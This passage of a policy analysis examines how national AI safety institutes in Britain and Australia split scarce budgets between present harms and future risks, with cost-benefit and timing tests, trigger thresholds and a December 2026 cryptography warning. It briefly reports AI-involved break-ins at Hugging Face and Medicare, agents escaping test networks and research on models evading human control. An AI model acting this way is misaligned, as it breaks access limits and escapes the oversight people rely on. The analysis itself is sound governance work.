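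If reports are late, last year's total should have kept growing after the year ended, and insurance claims may rise before the police figures do. Officials can check this by comparing each year's count at the same stage of reporting. If half of a year's attacks are known when the figures come out, last year's total of 40 was only 20 at this stage. A count of 40 this year would therefore mean that attacks have doubled.

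Officials can estimate how much each finding should change their minds. Suppose they start by thinking the three explanations equally likely, then learn that failed attempts in councils' logs have risen by half. They judge that this was 70% likely if defences improved, 30% likely if reports are late and 10% likely if gangs have not adopted AI. The probability that defences improved rises from 33% to 64% (0.7 ÷ 1.1). They then find that last year's total has barely grown since the year ended, which they judge 20% likely if reports are late and 80% likely under either of the other explanations. The probability that defences improved is now 80%. The inputs are guesses, but colleagues can dispute each one separately.

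All three explanations assume that the tests measure a step that holds gangs back. If the hardest part of extortion were collecting the ransom without getting caught, better hacking would make little difference, and the figures could stay flat for years.

These checks work only if testers, police and security teams divide an attack into the same steps. They can then ask which step has become easier in tests, whether criminals seek AI's help with it, and whether more attacks get past it. For example, AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can move between machines, but few of the malicious users in Anthropic's study asked for help with that. This is some evidence that attackers have been slow to use AI for that step, at least among the users Anthropic caught.

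The answer affects what the government should do first. Slow adoption gives it time to prepare, whereas late reports mean victims already need help.

### Money, staff and access to models

Australia's institute has much less money for this work than Britain's. The industry department, DISR, listed its funding as A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Only A$3.5 million of the four-year total was for the first year, which leaves an average of nearly A$9 million for each of the next three. Press reports give slightly different totals of A$29.4 million (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*) and A$29.9 million (Dudley-Nicholson, *AI on a budget*).

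The table compares this with the other published budgets. The last column uses Weatherall's conversions.

| Country | Published budget | Average per year | Roughly, in A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8m over four years | A$7.5m | 7.5m |
| UK | £240m over four years, before the increase of October 2026 | £60m | 115m |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$10m | 10m |
| Singapore | S$50m over five years, for a larger research centre | S$10m | 11m |

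The British figure comes from research plans published in October 2025 by DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department. The plans set aside £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years "to maintain current operations", a cut even before inflation. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, the budget would rise to £100 million a year.

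The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes the Canadian figure as an "initial budget". Singapore's figure probably overstates what its AI institute receives. The Digital Trust Centre, which houses the institute, describes the S$50 million as a grant for the whole centre, starting in October 2022, before the institute existed. The Edge Markets reports that the grant runs for five years.

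Britain's planned spending was therefore about 15 times Australia's, or about six times as much per person. Comparing spending per person makes sense for monitoring, because a larger country has more victims to count, but less sense for testing, because a model takes as much work to test in either country. Both budgets are tiny compared with the US$19 billion that, according to Weatherall, OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

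Most of the cost of testing is likely to be staff. The 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000, but AISI took five months to build the range. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. AISI also has more than £15 million in grant funding for research on solutions, so it can draw on people it does not employ. The Australian institute was still recruiting when senators questioned the industry minister, Tim Ayres, about its budget. If each employee cost A$250,000 a year including equipment, A$7.5 million would pay for 30 people.

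Those 30 people would need very different skills. Testing models takes engineers who can build a simulated network and stop an agent from escaping it. Monitoring takes statisticians, investigators and people who know how a fraud victim deals with a bank. Staff can't easily move from one task to the other, so a small institute has to choose between them when it hires.

Money also does not guarantee access to models. In April 2026 the Australian MP Kate Chaney argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that Britain's institute got to test Claude Mythos Preview early because it was well funded, while Australia had no such chance. She proposed spending up to A$100 million a year. A larger budget would probably help, since developers have more reason to share a model with testers who can find its flaws. But The Logic reported that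 Britain's institute struggled to get models before launch even after eight developers promised access in 2023.

American decisions can also cut off a foreign institute's access to models, whatever its budget. A member of the House of Lords said in June 2026 that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from everyone who was not a US citizen. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. It listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in the British system.

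Losing access mainly harms the work on future risks. Without access, an institute can still study police files, complaints and surveys from its own country, which no foreign institute is likely to do for it.

### How urgent work displaces long-range work

An incident has victims, attracts journalists and forces a minister to answer questions. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether reporting rules were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She wanted answers within two weeks.

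Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to make "urgent arrangements" for a meeting it had first requested in July. Both requests were reasonable, but a two-month delay to a threat model for 2029 would not prompt a letter to a minister.

AISI's own incident in July led to months of follow-up work. An incident that occupied ten people for three months would take up a tenth of a technical staff of 100, but a third of a staff of 30.

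If managers always put urgent work first, long-range work gets whatever time is left and can end without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose an institute with a fixed budget has 100 staff, 60 of whom work on incidents and requests from ministers. If that work grows by 20% a year, it will need 72 people after one year, 86 after two and 104 after three, leaving nobody for long-range work.

Giving priority to future dangers can be just as unfair to people whom AI harms today. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people equals 10,000 expected deaths, so a body that ranked dangers by expected deaths would put it above almost any harm it has recorded. If the true chance were 0.01%, the figure would be 100. Experts may not be able to tell those two probabilities apart with today's evidence, so the ranking could depend on a number that nobody can check.

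Ranking by deaths also leaves out much of the harm that AI already does. Weatherall lists voice cloning, more sophisticated scams, apps that create fake nude images, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. A ranking by deaths would not count the harm to a woman whose classmates share a fake nude image of her.

### The dispute over priorities

Britain's turn to security in February 2025 made this conflict public. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a narrowing, saying that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

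Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the government's institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as cyber-attacks on the models and the extraction of sensitive training data by an enemy. But Khlaaf warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would allow systems to be approved before they were ready, and called for evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. Khlaaf's main concern was that a focus on security might produce weak tests, not that the government worried too much about the future.

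The worry about independence has since become more relevant. HM Treasury's October 2026 package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict of interest is limited because the lab will detect biological threats rather than judge those companies' models. Still, a government that relies on a company for free access to its models has a reason to avoid disputes with that company.

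Defenders of the change also have a good case. National security tests require secret information and rare skills, so it makes sense for the institute to concentrate on them while other parts of government deal with social harms. In the October speech, Narayan said that the government's responsibility begins with protecting people from "new social harms", and gave the ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent as an example. The institute also continued its long-range work. In a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was studying whether models could evade human control. It was also supporting the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems follow human goals.

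The clearest loss from the change was work on bias. The division of labour that the defenders describe is weakest there, because existing equality and data-protection regulators can investigate a biased system once someone is using it but do not have the institute's access to models before release.

Kate Conroy, the head of Australia's institute, said at a forum in Sydney in July 2026 that it would address both frontier risks and the immediate harms affecting Australians, with attention to the most marginalised and vulnerable people. Canada has made a similar promise for part of its programme. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, received C$27 million to research both short-term and long-term risks for the country's institute, with work ranging from detecting AI-generated content to evaluating advanced models.

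Conroy's plan is attractive because it does not require officials to tell one group of victims that they matter less. But it does not settle what the institute will drop when it is short of staff. In *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, the journalist CW pointed out that even choosing which risks to study is a consequential decision for a body with "no real powers" and a modest budget. CW also mentioned a third concern, that Australia might miss out on AI's benefits. Ayres told senators that the institute would "get stronger and better over time", which may be true, but does not help decide what should come first this year.

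### Whether the two tasks compete

Work on present risks competes with work on future ones for money and managers' attention. If an institute spends A$250,000 on an engineer to test models for self-replication, it cannot spend that money on an investigator to read fraud files.

Tracking present risks and anticipating future ones compete much less for data, because case files and developers' records of misuse serve both tasks. An investigator who samples fraud files to estimate how often criminals use cloned voices will also notice the first case in which an AI agent ran the whole conversation.

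Many defences also protect against both present and future threats. A council that keeps good backups will recover faster from an attack, whether it comes from one of today's gangs or from a future AI agent acting without human direction. HM Treasury's package includes money for other such defences, with £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £65 million for monitoring disease and developing treatments. Better disease monitoring would help in a natural outbreak even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a pathogen.

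Only some work helps with both present and future risks. Testing whether a model favours some job applicants over others gives almost no evidence about whether it could copy itself to another computer. Research on controlling much more capable systems does little to help a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake image of her. Work that serves both tasks reduces the need to choose between them, but an institute would still have to choose, because funding only such work would neglect harms like these.

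In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested some critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the claim about public opinion, but weaker evidence about institutes, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than an institute can fund work on both.

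The line between present and future harms is also moving. In July 2026 the assistant minister Andrew Charlton told the Sydney forum that powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended". At the time, the government did not know about the Medicare break-in. The break-in was a present incident for Services Australia and also early evidence about loss of control, so the same investigation helped with both tracking present risks and anticipating future ones.

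### The evidence dilemma

Even a well-staffed institute faces the evidence dilemma. If it acts on weak evidence, it may waste money or do harm, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late.

Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance of an AI-enabled disaster that would cost £10 billion, and a £200 million programme would halve that chance. The programme would prevent £250 million of expected losses, so it seems worth the money. If the chance were really 2%, the programme would prevent only £100 million. A year of research might show which figure was closer, but the disaster could happen during that year.

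The case for acting early rests on the speed of change and on harm that nobody can undo. Nobody can recall a downloaded open-weight model or bring back the victims of an epidemic. Evidence can also arrive so slowly that people die while governments wait for certainty. In the speech, Narayan praised the factory inspectorate that Britain founded in 1833 with four inspectors. Lucy Deane, one of its later inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. People are still dying from exposure decades ago.

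Another argument for patience, besides cost, is that early action can injure people and make later warnings less credible. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. It vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, and officials stopped the programme within months. A government could make a similar mistake with AI if it acts on a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. For example, models scored high on biology questions but did not clearly help novices in the laboratory.

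Part of the disagreement comes from treating every danger alike. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based international organisation, match the response to how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it:

| Kind of harm | Recommended priority |
|---|---|
| Frequent and fast-spreading | Respond quickly and contain it |
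| Slow to build up, with a longer time to intervene | Keep monitoring and adjust early |
| Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before deployment, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down |
| Other | Routine oversight and periodic review |

Separating reversible harms from irreversible ones makes the dilemma smaller. A government can safely wait for more evidence about a harm it can reverse next year, which frees staff to work on harms it could not reverse. But it still has to judge which kind a new danger is, often on the same weak evidence.

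### Ways of organising the work

There are few national AI safety bodies, and the oldest is three years old, so their results cannot yet show which way of working is best. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and other fields.

Separate teams for present and future harms would protect long-range researchers from the daily demands of incidents, and each team could hire the specialists it needs. But information can be slow to pass between teams. News of the Medicare breach was held up between agencies for nine days, and two teams within an institute could have a similar problem if they have different managers and databases. Australia plans to have one team follow both kinds of harm, which should make it easier to spot connections between them but gives the long-range work less protection.

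A shared risk register would list present and future harms together and score them on the same scale, so managers would have to compare them openly. Britain's National Risk Register shows that governments can do this for floods and terrorism, although its wide probability bands and reliance on precedent suit AI less well. Officials would also still have to decide how much risk is too much. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of any definition of acceptable harm first in its list of gaps.

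Reserving a fixed share of the budget for future risks would stop urgent work from taking all of it. Google has a similar rule for the engineers who keep its services running. They should spend no more than half their time on operational work, such as answering alerts, and the rest on preventing future failures. Google presents the rule as a success but offers no comparison group. For a safety body, the right share is a guess, and ministers may override it in a crisis. Even so, a rule would force them to make that decision openly, which nobody in the invented institute of 100 people ever did.

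Regular review of each threat model has the most direct support, because an outdated decision about internet access contributed to AISI's July incident. Annual reviews would be too slow for cyber risks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with about 1.6 times in three months. A new test result or a serious incident should also prompt an unscheduled review.

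A small institute could combine these arrangements by keeping a single list of threat models, reviewing the fastest-changing ones every quarter, and reserving some staff time for dangers that have not yet caused an incident. At each review, it would bring together the testers and the people who count cases, and ask them to explain any conflict between their results.

The reviewers would need cases to discuss, and many governments have no reliable way to collect them. Qiao and colleagues used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

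## How a warning becomes government action

A safety body can warn of a danger, but someone else, usually a minister, must decide how to respond. The minister needs to know whether the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks and whether there is still time for action to work, and a short calculation helps with each question.

### Whether acting is worth the cost

Acting now is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

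*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

In this cost test, *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a cyber-attack that would cost the country £2 billion, and better defences would prevent half the loss:

0.1 × 0.5 × £2bn = £100m

The defences are worth buying at any price up to £100 million.

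Officials seldom know the probability, so it is often easier to ask how likely the attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. That break-even probability is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). For the same £2 billion attack, with invented costs:

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the response | £1m | 2% | 2.5% |
| Give public bodies offline backups | £20m | 25% | 4% |
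| Replace outdated computer systems | £100m | 50% | 10% |
| Suspend a widely used AI service for six months | £600m | 60% | 50% |

Two advisers who put the chance of an attack at 5% and 20% disagree about replacing the computers, but both should want the rehearsal and the backups. The evidence dilemma is therefore less severe for cheap measures than for expensive ones.

Measures can overlap, so one can reduce the benefit of another. Once the backups have cut the possible loss to £1.5 billion, new computers that prevent half of the remaining loss save £750 million, and their break-even probability rises from 10% to about 13%.

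Disagreement among experts doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. If a minister thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is 10%, and the defences are still worth £100 million. The cost test is weakest for a catastrophe, because nobody can put a credible price on one. Under the test, a certain cost of £100 million also counts as equal to a 10% chance of losing £1 billion, although most people who insure their homes would rather pay the certain cost.

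### Whether there is still time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment the harm becomes possible or likely. Response time is how long the government needs to decide on a defence, pay for it and put it in place. If the response time is longer than the lead time, the defence will be late.

Suppose criminals could carry out a new kind of attack once AI models can complete tasks four times as long as they can today. At the eight-month doubling time in AISI's Trends Report, models would reach that level after two doublings, or 16 months. A defence started today that takes 24 months would be ready eight months too late.

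The lead time may be a little longer if criminals have to wait for an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks, so the attack would become possible after 20 to 23 months, still before the defence was ready.

Progress may also have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If the doubling time fell from eight months to four, the 16 months would shrink to eight.

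A late defence can still be worth having. If the danger lasts two years and the £2 billion loss would be spread evenly over that time, a defence that arrives eight months late covers two-thirds of the period and is worth about £67 million instead of £100 million. With a four-month doubling time, it would cover only a third and be worth about £33 million.

Governments can shorten their response time more easily than they can slow down AI. They can choose a supplier, draft emergency rules or agree who will pay before they are sure they need the defence. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" kept her up at night.

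### Trigger thresholds

A trigger threshold is a level of measured capability or harm, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due. It saves time because officials have already argued about what to do before the result arrives. A usable threshold needs five parts:

- a measure, including the conditions of the test
- a level
- an action
- a person responsible for taking it
- a deadline

The longer the response takes, the lower the level has to be. Suppose a danger would begin when models can complete 40-hour tasks, and the defence takes 24 months. If the length of task models can complete doubles every eight months, the government has to start three doublings early, when models can complete 5-hour tasks (40 ÷ 2³ = 5). With AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it has to start about five doublings early, when models can complete 70-minute tasks.

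The test conditions matter just as much. AISI's figures for leading models were about 2 hours with a small token budget and 14 hours with a large one, so a five-hour trigger would have been met only with the large budget.

Chance can also determine the result. Suppose the government will act if a model completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach that threshold 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors at little extra cost.

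Some dangers have no obvious threshold for government action. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards. One possible measure is how much AI progress has sped up, but METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up had a range of about 1.3 to 3. A government that had promised to act at twofold could not have known from this estimate whether progress had reached that threshold. To deal with this uncertainty, a government could set two thresholds, with inexpensive preparation at the lower one and restrictions on developers at the higher one.

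### Measures worth taking even if the warning is wrong

Some measures bring benefits that don't depend on the warning. Offline backups, for example, also help after a fire or an ordinary software failure. If those benefits are worth £15 million, the net cost of the £20 million backups is £5 million, and their break-even probability falls from 4% to 1%. If they are worth more than £20 million, the government should buy the backups even without a warning.

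A cheap measure still has to address the threat. On 2 December 2026, after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and the state pension, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account, saying this would "add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). A second account would help a customer whose bank went offline, but it would not help a pensioner if the department could not send the money.

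False alarms will be common even if the government follows the cost test perfectly. If it acts on warnings that each have a 10% chance of being right, about nine in ten will be wrong. The programme still pays for itself, but voters and ministers mainly notice the false alarms.

A false alarm also does less visible harm, because people may ignore the next warning. If it halved the number of organisations that follow later advice, the next warning would prevent a quarter of the loss instead of half, and be worth £50 million less. With a 90% chance that today's warning is a false alarm, the expected damage is £45 million, so a response that would otherwise justify spending £100 million justifies only £55 million. Warnings that state a probability should do less damage when nothing happens, because they tell the public to expect some false alarms.

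A successful response can also look like a false alarm. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent computers from misreading the year 2000. Few systems failed, and people still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary.

### From test results to ministers

A test result can quickly lead to a minister's decision. In April 2026 AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. Such a letter is quick to issue and costs almost nothing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

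Security agencies need more detail than a public letter can contain, such as which step of an attack has become easier and what would stop it. With that detail, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can turn a finding into technical advice.

Crisis exercises test whether the people who receive a warning know what to do with it. In an exercise about an AI agent operating out of control in other people's computers, participants could work out who may order the agent's developer to switch it off, whom to call at the company at night, and when to tell the public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for reports of software flaws, a weakness that an exercise might have exposed beforehand.

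An exercise helps only if someone acts on its findings. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, they had not finished acting on most of the exercise's 22 lessons.

#### The measures of 12 October

After the summer's incidents, the Cabinet Office announced a package of measures at very different stages:

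| Measure | Stage on 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Two pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government planned to extend them |
| Preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents | The NCSC and AISI had begun work |
| Reporting serious AI incidents and near misses | The government would consider how to do it |
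| Protecting hospitals and utilities from loss of control | The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Checking developers' claims about their systems (AI verification) | Details would follow in the coming months |

Only the pilots have produced results so far. They are also the package's best example of a measure worth taking even if the threat from AI proves smaller than feared, because repairing a flaw stops human hackers too. The total of 1,000 flaws indicates how much work the pilots did but not how much risk they removed, because ten flaws that let an intruder into the benefits system would matter more than hundreds on a server that holds nothing valuable.

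The work on agents is at an earlier stage but addresses a gap. The Cabinet Office warned that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are organised to handle. This affects the timing test, because a committee that meets the next morning may be too late to respond to an agent that has been running overnight.

Near-miss reporting had made the least progress relative to its importance. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and called a breach like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The bill was already in the House of Lords by then, which left limited time to add a reporting duty.

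#### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated their four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham 29 November, a Sunday. It appeared the next day, at Burnham's request, as he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair other committees. The Straits Times quotes two judgements from it, besides the one about the limits of current safety methods:

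- Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so AI that can improve itself with no help from people "has come a lot closer in recent months".
- The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant consequences.

Burnham had probably heard of the danger before the letter. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. Publishing the letter still put the institute's judgement on the record, so that MPs can later ask what the government did about it.

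The directors were right to admit their uncertainty, but a minister cannot put "highly uncertain" into the cost test. Even a wide probability range would help. Suppose a £500 million programme would prevent a tenth of a £100 billion loss. The programme breaks even if the probability of the loss is 5%, so a range of 10–30% would justify it. With a range of 1–30%, ministers would still need to find out whether the probability is above 5%.

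Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
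- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it

AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Burnham was also responding to the attack on the DWP, which had forced services offline the week before. He said there was evidence AI had assisted it, although the investigation was still under way. He ordered an inquiry into the cause, an expert review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

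The attack that had already happened led to specific reviews involving named departments, while the forecast about self-improving AI led to a committee, a set of principles and a summit deadline a year away. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because officials know how to inspect a hacked department and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable AI system. But at a doubling time of 4.7 months, there would be about two and a half doublings before the summit deadline.

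Burnham said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The apparent rise may partly reflect closer scrutiny, because investigators have more reason to look for AI after a string of widely reported outages.

The government again promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill covers data centres, IT providers and essential services such as health, energy and water. The government will add only a commitment to review whether its own services should be covered, so the rules may not apply to the next attack on a department like the DWP. Reporting attacks on essential services would also do little to reveal a near miss in a developer's own tests.

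### Acting before any known harm: the cryptography warning

In December 2026, governments acted on a danger that AI had revealed, and they did so before anyone was known to have exploited it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, a software update cannot repair these weaknesses, and organisations have to replace the affected algorithms.

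The information reached different people at different times:

| When | Who learned or acted |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and promptly tell the US government |
| Before 3 December | The US government tells the NCSC through classified channels; the internet company Cloudflare also receives a briefing |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) publishes advice, and the NCSC issues its own; eight technology companies support faster replacement |
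| 3 December | The NCSC confirms to journalists that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publicly describe their part |

Telling the government and major defenders first gave them time to prepare before criminals knew where to look. The two companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, published their methods or given the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long the government took to act.

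#### What the agencies advised

The NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of America's most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to resist future quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the practical steps. They include making an inventory of the cryptography in use, identifying equipment that can't be updated, and moving to the latest version of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

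The three US agencies involved also said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, asked organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. That is sensible, because a rushed replacement can disable a hospital's computers.

The deadlines varied much more than the advice. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC's tone became more urgent, but it kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Two technology companies can replace their systems faster than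 a whole country can, but the organisations that know most about the weaknesses have set themselves the earliest deadline. Other organisations may reasonably take that as a sign that they should move sooner.

#### The timing test for secrets

Encrypted data can be at risk before anyone is able to read it. The NSA notice, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The researcher Michele Mosca devised a version of the timing test for this problem:

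time to replace the cryptography + time the data must stay secret > time until someone can break it

If the inequality is true, some secrets will leak. Suppose a hospital finishes replacing its cryptography at the start of 2031 and must keep patient files secret for ten years. A file it sends just before the change is safe only if the old cryptography remains unbroken until 2041. Delay is also risky because some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

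The response would have been much slower if the US standards agency had not already published post-quantum standards in 2024 to protect against a different danger, quantum computers. Those standards provided a replacement when AI found weaknesses in the old algorithms. Governments will rarely happen to have a defence ready for other AI threats.

On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack poses no practical danger, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore advises organisations to prepare for faster change in cryptography. Agility means knowing where each algorithm is used and being able to replace it without rebuilding everything around it, which is useful whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

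#### What secrecy cost

The NSA issued its vague warning two days after Anthropic's theoretical paper, and the two were easy to confuse. Otto's article of 2 December linked the NSA's advice to the paper. A reader could have concluded that the *new* standards were in trouble and delayed the replacement that the NSA wanted to speed up.

The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. One sentence in the NSA's original notice could have prevented the confusion without helping an attacker.

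Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. These protect much of the internet, so the advice is cautious but does not help an organisation decide which system to replace first.

The case also shows that a national AI safety body may play little part in a major AI warning. The companies' statement refers readers to the NSA and doesn't mention an AI safety body. Britain learned of the discovery because an American agency chose to pass it on. This worked well this time because the two countries have cooperated on intelligence for decades. A country without such a partner would have had to wait for the public notice.

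### Where the chain breaks

A warning can fail at any of four points, even if the institute's research is sound.

The institute may never see the model. In September 2026 AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeated a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in Parliament. The White House's request to developers lasted 17 days, which matters little against a lead time of 16 months. It matters much more if a company releases the model during those 17 days or is already using it internally.

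AISI may find a danger and be unable to stop it. In October, Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is good advice, but each company decides whether its own controls are adequate and can release a model even if it disagrees with AISI's assessment.

The British government has not published trigger thresholds for AI, so people outside government may not know what result would lead to action. A published threshold could tell criminals which models are most useful, and developers could tune a model to score just below it. But if a threshold is secret, Parliament cannot tell whether a model has crossed it or whether ministers have quietly raised it. The government could show its thresholds to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already examine secret material.

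Finally, a warning may have no one responsible for acting on it. AISI addressed its letter to the prime minister, who cannot personally supervise the response to every danger in it. Loss of control, for example, has no entry in the National Risk Register and so no responsible department, though the new Cabinet committee could assign one.

When a coroner in England and Wales reports that someone should act to prevent future deaths, the recipient does not have to follow the advice, but must reply within 56 days and explain what action they will take or why they will take none. Ministers could accept the same duty for AISI's most serious warnings. This would only partly solve the problem, because they could still decide not to act, but someone would have to sign a reply explaining why.

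### Whether Britain should have legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Its government has yet to pass such a law. Three powers tend to get mixed together in this debate, and they have different costs:

| Power | Problem it would address | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report serious incidents and near misses | Governments learn late or never | Defining which events count |
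| Require access to models for testing | Companies or foreign governments can refuse it | Most leading developers are in the United States |
| Delay or block a release | A developer can ignore a finding | Tests can be wrong, and delay is expensive |

The best argument for legal powers is that voluntary cooperation is least reliable when the stakes are high. A company has most reason to refuse a test when it expects a bad result or fears that a rival will launch first. Legal powers would also be fairer to companies that cooperate, which now accept scrutiny and delay that their competitors can avoid. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release. Unless the government has a right to inspect those tests, its answer has to rest partly on trust in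 the developers.

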